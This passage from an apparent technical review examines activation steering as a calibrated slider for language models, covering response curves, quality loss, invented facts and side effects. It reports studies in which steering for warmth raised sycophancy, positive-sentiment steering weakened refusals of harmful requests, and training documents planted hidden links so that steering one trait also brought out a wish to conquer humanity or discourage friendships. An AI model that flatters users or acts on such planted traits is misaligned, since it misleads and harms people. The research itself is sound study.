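For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They used the difference of means at layer 15 as the steering direction. They then steered with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the responses from 0 to 100 on the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

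The trait score typically followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate coefficient and then declining, while coherence and relevance fell across the whole range. A judge can find little extraversion in incoherent text. Most personas had negative slopes over the tested range, so someone who looked only at the steerability score would conclude that those controls worked backwards. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting ones, improved with stronger steering.

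How widely the inverted U applies depends on the range of coefficients tested. Tan and colleagues stopped at 1.5. Bas and Novak's description suggests that they added their difference of means at full length. If so, a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the whole average gap between the two groups, and most of their grid lies far beyond the activations of the examples. Their results are good evidence that a slider needs a limit, but they don't show what happens at negative coefficients or at fractions of a unit, where a designer would probably put most of the slider's range.

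The differences between types of behaviour are harder to interpret. In the sweep over coefficients, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner, and public figures did worst. In a separate comparison, average scores were 90.8 for personality traits, 71.3 for misalignment behaviours, 67.1 for persona archetypes and 51.4 for public figures. Public figures came last in both, but the order of the other types differed. A plain instruction to the same model scored 89.1 on public figures, and Bas and Novak argue that steering can shift a model's manner but can't supply biographical facts. That is plausible for Marie Curie but less convincing as a general rule, since the same paper's sweep found personas easier to bring out than personality traits.

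Designers would like to know whether a slider will work before they build it. Bas and Novak tested one possible predictor, the separation between the positive and negative examples, and found practically no relation to the average trait score after steering (a correlation of −0.045 across the 50 behaviours). This result is not entirely clear, because they first describe the separation as a difference between activations and then, in the list of statistical tests, as a difference between the trait scores of the examples, which is a different quantity.

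Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that separation does predict success. On 36 sets of two-option questions, steering worked more reliably where the positive and negative activations lay further apart along the steering direction. One of his measures, the discriminability index, compares the distance between the two averages with the spread within each group. Two groups whose averages are 2 apart are well separated if each has a spread of 0.2, but overlap heavily if each has a spread of 2. The raw distance is the same in both cases, which may be why it predicts so little. The studies also measured success differently. Braun tested shifts between two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak tested free text under strong steering. The discriminability index seems better than raw distance for screening candidate directions, but someone would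 have to test it on free text first.

With more examples, the effect also kept growing over a wider range of coefficients. For the vegan persona, the effect of directions from small sets peaked at low coefficients, while the effect of directions from larger sets kept increasing as the coefficient rose toward 10. Bas and Novak suggest that around ten examples are enough to find a direction and that a hundred or more reduce the noise in it.

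### A dial tested on people

The most thoroughly checked steering control comes from an experiment on companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend, as a drug trial varies a dose. At the positive end of the scale, the model is warm, jokes and claims to have feelings, and at the negative end it is cold and formal.

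They trained a direction for Llama 3.1 70B on pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama itself generated these examples. During training, the direction was added or subtracted at random. Adding it had to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely and the relationship-avoiding one less likely, and subtracting it had to do the reverse. They trained directions at different layers and in two sizes of model, then picked one that changed behavior steeply as the setting increased, with little loss of coherence.

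The range of settings shrank at each stage of testing. Automatic measures covered settings from −20 to 20 and were stable only between −2 and 2. Between −1 and 1, most results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities stayed within 2 to 5% of the unsteered model's results, but they got worse at ±1.5. The trials with people used settings of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

Kirk and colleagues found that each unit of steering added 2.39 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking. Prompts asking for matching levels of the behaviour added 0.78 points per unit with GPT-4o and 1.83 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a simulated user asked for a different style midway through a conversation, the steered model's score changed by less than 0.25 points even at ±1.5, while the prompted models' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5.

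The comparison of slopes has weaknesses. The three slopes come from three different models, and the researchers decided which wording corresponded to which setting, so the unit for prompts is partly their choice. GPT-4o graded the responses, including its own. The 245 test items were also used to select the steering direction, which may make it look more effective than it is. A steeper slope means a wider range of effect, but the steps within that range may still be uneven. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) reports a steeper slope for its method than for the comparison method on 30 of 35 properties, which also doesn't establish that the steps were equal.

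As a second check, 297 people in a calibration study read conversations generated at settings from −1.5 to 1.5, and held some of their own. They rated the model on six scales from 0 to 100, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. The average of these ratings rose with the setting in a strong linear trend, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. Kirk and colleagues also fitted quadratic curves, which can bend, and a version that treats every setting as a separate category. These fits come closer than a slope alone to testing whether equal steps in the setting produce equal changes in the ratings. Few other steering controls have had any such test with human raters.

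The control also raised sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them, just as steadily, from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Participants in the trials saw a smaller difference because their settings ranged only from −1 to 1. Still, anyone who turns this control up for warmth also gets more agreement, which a response curve for warmth alone would not show.

In the main trial, about 2,000 UK adults talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, and they found it most engaging at a setting of 0.5 and less engaging at 1. The reversal was in how much they liked the model; perceived relationship-seeking had not reversed in the calibration study. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar case. Steering against overconfidence brought a model's stated confidence closer to its real accuracy up to a moderate strength, but beyond that the match stopped improving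 or got worse in most tests. If stronger steering keeps lowering stated confidence, stated confidence will eventually fall below the model's accuracy. A response curve should therefore plot the target property rather than the quality of the result, because a control can be monotonic and still have its best setting in the middle.

### The case for a linear control of style

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, set out to build a control whose effect is continuous and linear. Their main test case is conceptual complexity, ranging from explanations for beginners to explanations for specialists. They also control formality.

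Wang, Yao and Chen try to keep content, such as the topics of the example texts, out of the steering direction. They train a small add-on to the weights that makes the model write formally, and another that makes it write informally. They run the same text through the model with and without each add-on and take the difference in activations. Because the text is the same in both runs, the difference should reflect the style that the add-on introduced. They reverse the sign of the differences from the informal add-on, so that all of them point toward formality, and keep only the eight principal components with the most variation. They then combine the differences into one direction using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which is less affected by extreme examples than a mean. While the model writes, the software adds this direction at several layers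 (18 to 23 in Qwen2.5-7B).

The two ends of the control produce very different text. On a 10-point scale of difficulty, GPT-4.1 rated the Qwen model's answers 8.42 at the complex end and 2.77 at the simple end. The corresponding ratings for formality were 8.61 and 2.22. The method can learn both ends from simple texts alone. ReFT, an earlier method that trains a change to the activations, could not do this, and a negative coefficient produced repetition and invented facts instead of the opposite style. With Llama 3.1 8B, simpler answers were also less accurate, scoring 4.06 for scientific accuracy at the simple end and 7.44 at the complex end.

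The evidence for linearity is weaker. Wang, Yao and Chen plot the scores against coefficients from about −40 to 40 and call the relation approximately linear, but the main text gives no measure of fit and no count of reversals on individual questions. A smooth average could hide many small switches, for the reason given above. In the human evaluation, three annotators compared the outputs of three methods on 50 questions and chose Causal-Steer as best in 65.3% of the judgements for complex text and 59.3% for simple text. They saw only the two end points, so their votes show that the ends are good but give no evidence about the steps between them.

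The effect could plausibly still be linear over a limited range, since the middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, and so is the rising side of an inverted U. Wang, Yao and Chen report that fluency and relevance deteriorate at extreme settings. Their scale also runs only from 1 to 10, so scores cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. To support a claim of equal steps, they would need to name a range, report the size of each step within it, and repeat the measurement on questions not used to choose the range.

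### Putting different controls on one scale

Raw coefficients have arbitrary units, so we can't tell which control has the larger effect by comparing the Causal-Steer plot, which runs to 40, with Kirk's dial, which runs to 1. Defining the slider by the change it produces solves this problem. *Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) does this for image generators, where a formula can measure many properties exactly. For example, the paper measures lighting direction as the average brightness of the right half of the picture minus that of the left half.

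They train a small add-on to the generator's weights for each property, and then calibrate it. They generate images for a fixed set of prompts at a series of rising coefficients and record the average change in the property. They also measure its natural range, the distance from the 5th to the 95th percentile among ordinary images. The end of the slider goes at the lowest coefficient where the average change reaches a chosen share of that range, which was 0.6 for the appearance sliders. In symbols, a slider position $r_k$ between −1 and 1 sets the coefficient

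$$\alpha_k = r_k\, \alpha_k^{\star}$$

where $\alpha_k^{\star}$ is the coefficient at the end of the slider. If the measured curve dips, the method carries the highest value so far forward, so that a local reversal can't push the end of the slider further out.

In an invented example, a property has a natural range of 0.5, so the end of the slider should produce a change of 0.30. Coefficients of 1, 2 and 3 produce changes of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. The change first reaches 0.30 two thirds of the way from 1 to 2, so the slider ends at 1.67. A weaker control that adds only 0.03 per unit would need a slider that ends at 10 to produce the same change.

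If the effect grows linearly up to a coefficient of 1, moving the first slider halfway produces roughly a quarter of its full effect. The midpoint is a coefficient of 0.83, which would change the property by about 0.08. Calibrating the end points puts different controls on a common scale but does not make their steps equal in effect. The procedure also measures only positive coefficients, and sets the negative end of the slider by mirroring the positive end.

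When all five appearance sliders used the same coefficient, the strongest had 63.2 times the effect of the weakest at the end points. Calibration on four image descriptions reduced this ratio to 2.2 on six others.

Chen and colleagues also tested for reversals, on 553 prompts with five settings of the lighting slider, and report that 98.9% of the sweeps were monotone. They count a sweep as monotone if the rank correlation between setting and effect is above 0.8. This criterion is slightly loose, because a five-setting sweep in which the effects at two neighbouring settings are swapped still has a rank correlation of 0.9 and passes. The result is still strong, because the average correlation was 0.995, so at most a few per cent of the sweeps can have had such a reversal.

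A slider can move a property in the requested direction but by the wrong amount, and this is clearest when two sliders are used at once. Both properties moved in the requested direction in 96.7% of cases, but only 45.2% of cases passed when Chen and colleagues also required effects close to the requested size, little change in other properties, and an image that still resembled the original.

Fewer properties of text can be measured exactly. Length and reading grade have formulas, and the rescaling by Chang and colleagues uses the same idea as the natural range of an image property. Warmth needs a judge. Kirk and colleagues used one to relate their dial to familiar products. They scored 100 chatbots on the scale of relationship-seeking and found that the median model released in 2025 matched a setting of 0.28. A user could understand that number without knowing anything about activations.

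*Persona Dosing* (2026) calibrates the slider across its whole range. A user asks for a trait score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, and the software looks up the strength that should produce it. The lookup comes from isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls. For the scores of 2, 4, 7 and 5 in the earlier example, it would replace the last two with their average, giving 2, 4, 6 and 6. A request for 5 would then lead to a setting of 0.5, halfway between the settings that give 4 and 6. A request for 6 would lead to a setting of 1, where the measured score was 7. The smoothing hides the drop from 7 to 5 but makes the lookup less accurate, so *Persona Dosing* checks each chosen strength on separate questions and reports how far the result misses the target. For some traits, certain targets lie outside the range of the fitted curve, and rescaling the slider cannot reach them.

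## What strong steering does to the quality of the text

When a designer calibrates a slider by its effect, the text may break down before the effect reaches the chosen size. A control's usable range is the set of coefficients at which the effect is visible and the text stays fluent and on task. The lower limit is the smallest coefficient whose effect can be distinguished from random variation between samples. The upper limit depends on how much damage the designer will accept, so the designer needs a second curve that plots quality against the same coefficients.

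*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) plots results for a control that makes a model ask seven types of question. For every type, raising the coefficient improved the match with the requested type but lowered a score for fluency and format. The plot joins the points with a line only while the fluency and format score is above 4.0, so each line ends at the highest coefficient that meets that threshold. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) covers steering toward fear and sadness and away from toxic language. It found that the effect levelled off, after which stronger steering added almost nothing while the text quickly became more repetitive.

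### Summaries with invented facts

Summaries are a good test of quality because a reader can check them against the source. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering on summaries of chat conversations, news articles and long scientific papers. It used thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and steered for topical focus, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Each steering direction was a difference of means over 100 pairs of texts, and the coefficients ranged from −5 to 5.

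Steering changed the summaries' topical focus, sentiment and readability, and at small coefficients their quality held up. When Llama 8B was steered for sentiment, for example, the similarity of its summaries to reference summaries stayed flat for coefficients between −1.5 and 1.5 and fell outside that range. Beyond 2 in either direction, the summaries from every model got substantially worse, though larger models kept their quality up to larger coefficients. At first the models made up facts that fit the steering direction, such as pleasant events that the source didn't mention. At still larger coefficients they repeated words associated with that direction. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability, which makes sense, since simpler wording doesn't require different facts.

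Steering for toxicity had almost no usable range. On its own, it produced toxic summaries only at coefficients of about 2 or more, but quality already dropped sharply above 1. Braun and colleagues think the models' safety training is the likely reason.

Invented details are easy to miss because a summary with a made-up happy ending can still be fluent, and a measure of repetition won't flag it. Braun and colleagues noticed the inventions by reading the output, and they caution that automated scores can't fully capture the subtle ones. An upper limit on steering strength based on fluency alone may therefore be too high for any task where facts matter.

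Prompts that encouraged or discouraged each property barely affected quality. With the smallest Llama model, average sentiment in the news summaries was −0.08 under a neutral prompt and 0.27 under an encouraging one. Steering gave 0.20 at a coefficient of 1 and 0.79 at a coefficient of 2, so only strong steering clearly beat the prompt. In larger models the two methods were about equal.

Combining prompting with steering gave the best balance between control and text quality. With an encouraging or discouraging prompt, Gemma 12B reached an average sentiment of about ±0.5 at coefficients of ±0.5, while steering alone needed coefficients of about ±1.5. At the same coefficient, the combination damages the text more than steering alone does, especially beyond 1, so it helps only if the designer lowers the coefficient. Braun and colleagues switch to the encouraging prompt as soon as the coefficient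 is above zero, so the effect of a slider built this way would probably jump at its first step.

### Scores that reward broken text

Many steering papers judge fluency by perplexity, which can improve when a text becomes repetitive, the typical sign of too much steering. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and lower values are taken to mean more natural text. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 1/0.1 = 10. After "food food food", the model may give another "food" a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of only 1.1 for that token.

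Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, looked for a better measure of fluency. They steered four models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, toward 60 concepts such as colours, and had a large model rate the fluency of the outputs. Its ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own ratings of 1,200 texts. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked these ratings more closely than perplexity did. For example, "Food food wonderful food" has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio tends to fall in longer texts, so comparisons need texts of similar length, but steering can change the length. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one of its three methods for steering toward compassion lengthened responses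 from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above.

When steering did bring a concept into the text, Macocco and colleagues found a significant loss of fluency and of attention to the prompt. Steering also had a much weaker effect on the instruction-tuned models than on the base models. Chatbots may therefore have a narrower range of usable steering strengths, because the minimum strength needed for an effect may rise while the maximum before the text degrades stays the same.

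### Preference and utility on one scale

Xu and colleagues calculate their two quantities, the pull toward a concept and the ability to produce a valid answer, from probabilities instead of a judge's scores. For each request they take a positive answer $A_p$ and a negative answer $A_n$, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assume that the probability of each answer is the probability of doing the task properly multiplied by the probability of leaning that way. This gives both quantities in log-odds:

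$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P(A_p)}{P(A_n)} \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P(A_p) + P(A_n)}{1 - P(A_p) - P(A_n)}$$

The invented figures below show the difference. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities.)

| Coefficient | Favourable review | Unfavourable review | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0100 | 1.1 | −3.2 |
| 1 | 0.0360 | 0.0040 | 2.2 | −3.2 |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 | 2.2 | −6.2 |

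A steering coefficient of 1 shifts the balance toward the favourable review without reducing utility. A coefficient of 4 produces the same balance but makes the model much less likely to write either review. A weakness of this measure is that utility also falls when the model writes a different, perfectly good review.

Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in a Gemma and a Qwen model. Preference rose almost linearly when steering strength was near zero, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Scaled changes to the weights gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to adding a vector.

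Training can improve the trade-off between steering strength and text quality. A method called SPLIT rewards keeping both the positive and negative answers probable, and making the positive one more probable by a minimum margin. On AxBench concepts in Gemma, a direction trained this way scored 1.85 out of 2 for the presence of the concept, and 1.65 when the score also covered fluency and following instructions. The best rival training method scored 1.70 and 1.56, and a difference of means scored 1.16 and 1.06.

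### Why strong pushes break the text

The usual explanation is that a model's later layers learn to work with only a limited region of activation space, because ordinary text never produces activations elsewhere. A small push stays in or near this region. A large one leaves it, and the later layers then turn the activation into text unreliably. Xu and colleagues call the region the activation manifold and describe the loss with a validity factor:

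$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $m$ is the coefficient, $m_0$ is the point where the steering line meets the region, and $L$ and $p$ set how quickly validity decays. The constants differ between positive and negative coefficients. Preference is then $(\alpha m + \beta)D(m) + b$, and utility is $\beta_u D(m) + b_u$.

Suppose $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$, $p = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, and $\beta$, $b$ and $b_u$ are zero. At steering coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Utility falls in proportion to validity, while preference rises from 0.8 to 1.0 and then falls back to 0.8. With $p = 0.5$, preference would level off instead of falling.

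These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with $R^2$ above 0.95 in most tests, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. The preference formula has nine adjustable constants, so it could fit many smooth curves, and the fit doesn't involve measuring how far any activation is from the region.

Experiments that deliberately change activations are more convincing. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to a model's activations on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Steering along this surface changed the answers smoothly and in order, while steering in a straight line produced patterns of output far from the model's normal ones. A search for activations that would produce the normal sequence of outputs found ones that closely followed the surface. Weekdays are much simpler than prose,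 however, so these results may not carry over to longer text.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) tests an architecture whose later layers keep only the strongest parts of an activation, which should remove stray activations that steering adds. As steering got stronger, fluency fell more slowly than in an ordinary model, and the highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 in the ordinary model. This fits the explanation that stray activations make the text less fluent, but the two models also differ in other ways.

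Braun and colleagues attribute both the repetition and the invented facts in strongly steered text to abnormal activations. This explanation would be wrong if text stayed normal when steering pushed activations far outside their usual range, or broke down while they were well inside it. It is more persuasive for the repetition than for the invented facts, because a cheerful but false summary could come from activations that are quite normal for cheerful text.

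### Rotation against addition

Adding a direction changes both where an activation points and how long it is. Some methods instead rotate the activation toward the steering direction and keep its length, in the hope of staying closer to normal activations. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether keeping the length is a good idea. Their general formula is

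$$y = \beta r \left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1 - \gamma^2}\, v\right)$$

where $r$ is the original length, $s$ is the steering direction, $v$ is the direction of everything else in the activation, and $\gamma$ is the cosine of the new angle with $s$. Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives a pure rotation.

For an activation of (0, 5), a steering direction of (1, 0) and a target $\gamma$ of 0.6, rotation gives (3, 4), which still has length 5. Addition reaches the same angle at (3.75, 5), with length 6.25. The second number represents everything other than the target property, and rotation reduces it from 5 to 4 while addition does not change it. Scaling the rotated vector by $\beta = 1.2$ gives (3.6, 4.8), which brings the second number most of the way back to 5.

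Aparin and Gaintseva compared these options in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only an activation's direction detected these properties about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. The effect of steering therefore depends mainly on the angle. But at strong settings, pure rotation damaged the text more than addition that produced the same angle. At $\gamma = 0.7$, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed scores for the target property by at most about 2.5 percentage points. The best length may be greater still, since 1.2 was the highest $\beta$ they tried and always gave the lowest perplexity.

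The perplexity measurements used Wikipedia passages rather than the steered model's own output. This avoids giving repetitive text a good score, but it doesn't show how the steered text reads.

The result rules out a simple version of the region explanation, in which any unusual length does harm. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of the original length leaves too little room for the context. Layers rescale an activation before computing a correction, so they get nearly the same input from (3, 4) as from (3.75, 5), but the correction then changes the shorter one more. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports that safeguards, including one that preserves length, made steered text more fluent. The two findings are compatible if its steering was moderate, because the penalty for pure rotation appears at strong settings.

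### Correcting the push from layer to layer

Another remedy spreads the push over many layers and adjusts it on the way. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, start from a method called Mean-AcT. At each layer it computes a difference of means, $r(k)$, after the earlier pushes have taken effect, and adds a multiple of this gap. They show that part of the gap can persist through the layers. PID steering, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms of a standard method in control engineering, uses a longer formula for the push:

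$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d \left(r(k) - r(k-1)\right)$$

If the gaps at three successive layers are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.6, with $K_p = 1$, $K_i = 0.1$ and $K_d = 0.05$, the third push is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.88. The middle term strengthens the push when a gap persists, and the last term weakens it when the gap is closing, to avoid overshooting. Nguyen and colleagues compute all the pushes in advance from example texts, so the method can't adjust when a particular response starts to go wrong.

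They used it to make two models less toxic:

| Model and method | Toxic responses | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unsteered | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 2B, Mean-AcT | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2B, PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama 8B, unsteered | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama 8B, Mean-AcT | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama 8B, PID | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

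On Llama, PID steering beat Mean-AcT on all three measures, although its generated text had higher perplexity under another model (6.08 against 5.71). On Gemma, it had the strongest effect of the nine methods tested, but also the highest Wikipedia perplexity and the lowest knowledge score. Mean-AcT with a larger coefficient might have done the same, and only comparing the two methods at equal effect or equal loss of quality would show whether it does.

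Braun and colleagues tried a remedy that reacts to the text. They skipped steering for any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect, as lowering the coefficient would.

### Choosing a setting under limits

Whatever the method, someone has to decide where the slider ends. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) state a rule for this in their work on Neural FOXP2, a control that makes Llama 3 8B default to Hindi or Spanish when a prompt doesn't specify a language:

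$$\text{maximise the gain, subject to} \quad \Delta S \ge -\tau_{\text{util}}, \quad \text{stability} \ge \tau_{\text{stab}}, \quad \text{leakage} \le \tau_{\text{leak}}$$

The gain is how much the probability of target-language tokens rises relative to English ones over the first three tokens of a response. $\Delta S$ is the change in task scores, so the first threshold limits the loss of quality. Stability measures whether the method finds nearly the same directions in resampled examples, and leakage measures how much the Hindi control also introduces Spanish. The designer sets all three thresholds. The rule is more useful than the reported gains, since Saha and colleagues state part of their main result as an expectation.

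An invented formality control shows how the limits decide the outcome.

| Coefficient | Gain in formality | Fluency (0 to 2) | Texts with a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.7 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 15% |

If the only requirement is a fluency of at least 1.6, the best steering coefficient is 1.5. Adding a 5% limit on false statements lowers it to 1.

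Saha and colleagues also describe a shortcut, taking the largest setting that meets the limits, which gives the same answer only if the effect keeps growing as the setting increases. With a looser fluency limit of 1.4 and no limit on false statements, the shortcut would choose 2, which gives less formality and worse text than 1.5. They then let the user multiply the chosen setting by a dial and describe dial values above 1 as still within the tested limits. That can't be true in general, because when the chosen setting is the largest that passes, any higher setting fails, so the dial should stop at 1.

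The designer should check the chosen setting on new prompts. They should also search for a setting separately in each direction, because a model may still write well when steered strongly toward formal text but deteriorate at a much lower strength when steered toward informal text.

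## Whether other properties change as well

Steering can change a text in ways the user didn't ask for, even when the text is still fluent, accurate and on task. To confirm that a control is disentangled, meaning that it changes only the target property, an evaluator has to measure other properties as well.

### The idea of disentanglement

The term "disentangled" comes from representation learning, the study of how neural networks turn raw data into lists of numbers that help with later tasks. A photograph of a face depends on a few underlying factors, such as the angle of the head, the lighting and the expression, and each factor affects thousands of pixels. Researchers wanted disentangled representations, in which each number would correspond to one factor, so that changing the number for lighting would relight the face without turning the head.

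Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, gave clear examples of one property changing along with another. Braun mentions that "doctor" − "man" + "woman" lands near "nurse". The step from "man" to "woman" should change only gender, but it also changes the profession. In Braun's geometric account, two properties are entangled when their directions are not perpendicular, because a step along one then also moves the activation along the other. He also mentions that steering toward positive sentiment made a language model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

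A steering control does not require a fully disentangled representation. The individual numbers in an activation can mix many properties, as long as each slider has a direction that changes one property of the text without changing the others.

### Properties that occur together in training text

Suppose the formal texts in a model's training data average 800 words and the informal ones 200. A designer can keep this difference out of the steering direction by choosing formal and informal examples of equal length. But the model has still learned that formal texts are longer. Once a steered text sounds formal, the later layers may make it longer even if the direction doesn't encode length. Better examples can't fix that, because the model's weights link formality to length.

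In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created links of this kind. They invented three characters and gave each one two behaviours with no natural connection. Acaciawl prefers owls to other animals and acacias to other trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries and news articles. The researchers mixed these documents with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B on the result.

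After this training the model showed almost none of these behaviours. Hahm and colleagues then computed a difference-of-means direction for one behaviour of each pair and steered with it. The target behaviour rose to 100% of answers, and the other one appeared too. At the most effective layers and coefficients, the preference for acacias reached 60%, the wish to conquer humanity 90% and the discouragement of friendships 70%. The same kind of steering had no such side effect in a copy of Qwen not trained on the documents, so the links came from the documents. Prompts that asked only for the first behaviour also brought out the second in 45 to 56% of answers.

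Ordinary training text probably links properties more weakly than these documents did. The documents described the two behaviours as belonging together, and those about Acaciawl were also meant to convey that anyone who prefers another animal prefers another tree. Formality and length are linked only by a tendency, though it appears in far more text. The side effects appeared only within limited ranges of layers and coefficients, so a designer who measures them may be able to choose a setting that avoids them.

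Side effects can also be hard to predict from the training data. Hahm and colleagues added documents that linked the second behaviour of each pair to a third, for example by linking discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. When they trained the model further on the first behaviour alone, the third appeared in 64 to 100% of answers, although no document described the first and third together. The experiment used further training rather than steering, but if the result also holds for steering, a designer who searched the training data for traits that tend to accompany formality would still miss some side effects.

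### Perpendicular directions with overlapping effects

If entanglement means that directions overlap, the obvious remedy is to choose directions at right angles. This often fails, because the effect of a push on the text depends on how the later layers respond to it. For a small push $v$, the change in property $i$ is roughly

$$\text{change in property } i \approx t_i \cdot v$$

where $t_i$ is a list showing how sensitive the property is to each number in the activation. A formality control leaves length alone if its direction is perpendicular to the sensitivities for length. Checking that it is perpendicular to the steering direction for length is a different test, since that direction came from averaging examples.

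Suppose that activations have two numbers, the formality direction is (1, 0) and the length direction is (0, 1). If the later layers add 0.5 to the length score for each unit of the first number and 1 for each unit of the second, then $t_{\text{length}}$ is (0.5, 1), and raising the formality control by one unit adds 0.5 to length even though the two directions are perpendicular. The sensitivities can also differ between prompts and change as the push gets larger, so a direction that doesn't change length in one case may change it in another.

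A right angle is also weak evidence that two properties are separate, because most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are the same. For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, its magnitude is typically about 1/64 (0.016).

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a model with 35 billion parameters along five directions, for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The largest cosine between any two directions was 0.086, yet steering one trait also changed others. The paper concludes that several distinct directions produced the same general change in behaviour, which it calls agency. Concentrating each direction in a small number of sparse autoencoder features did not prevent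 side effects either. For autonomy, 48 of the 16,384 features accounted for half of the direction's squared length.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found, across two models and five traits, that geometrically different directions, including perpendicular ones, could have the same effect on behaviour. The angle between two directions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effects on the text.

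*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) proposes a method that includes such a measurement. The method pairs each positive activation with a similar negative one, takes the differences, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them to find the components of the steering direction. It then steers with each component separately to see what it does, and filters the results. If the steering direction for formality had one component for vocabulary and another for length, a designer could keep the vocabulary component and drop the length component.

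### Measuring side effects in goal space

Chang and colleagues measure side effects by treating every text as a point in a "goal space". Each axis is a property, such as formality or length, scaled from 0 to 1. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the point the user wants and $\hat{z}$ the text the model returns. The steering error is the distance between the last two, $\lVert z^* - \hat{z} \rVert$. It has a part that lies along the requested change and a part perpendicular to it, and each gives a separate score:

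$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\text{error along the requested change}}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert} \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \frac{\text{error perpendicular to it}}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot, relative to the size of the requested change. The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, compares the movement perpendicular to the requested change with the total movement.

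Suppose a text scores 0.4 for formality and 0.4 for length, written as (0.4, 0.4). The user wants it more formal at the same length, so the goal is (0.7, 0.4). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.6).

- The output is 0.1 short of the goal in formality and 0.2 over it in length, so the steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} = 0.22$.
- The user asked for a change of 0.3 and the model fell 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 = 0.33.
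- The text moved 0.2 in each property, a total distance of 0.28, of which 0.2 was sideways. The side-effect share is 0.2/0.28 = 0.71.

The share is the sine of the angle between the change the user requested and the change that occurred. Here that angle is 45 degrees, so the share is 0.71 even though formality and length changed by the same amount. A share of 0.5 means an angle of 30 degrees, where the unrequested change is a little over half as large as the change in the requested direction.

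The share also doesn't measure the size of the side effect. If the model had returned a text at (0.40, 0.42), the share would be 1, although few readers would notice the difference in length. A model that copied the original text would have no side effects, but it would fail to carry out the request. Readers therefore need to consider the three scores together.

When the user asks for several changes at once, the share also includes errors in their proportions. If the user asks for formality and length to rise by 0.3 each, but they rise by 0.4 and 0.1, the share is 0.51. The user asked for both properties to change, so this isn't a side effect in the usual sense.

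### Rewriting texts on request

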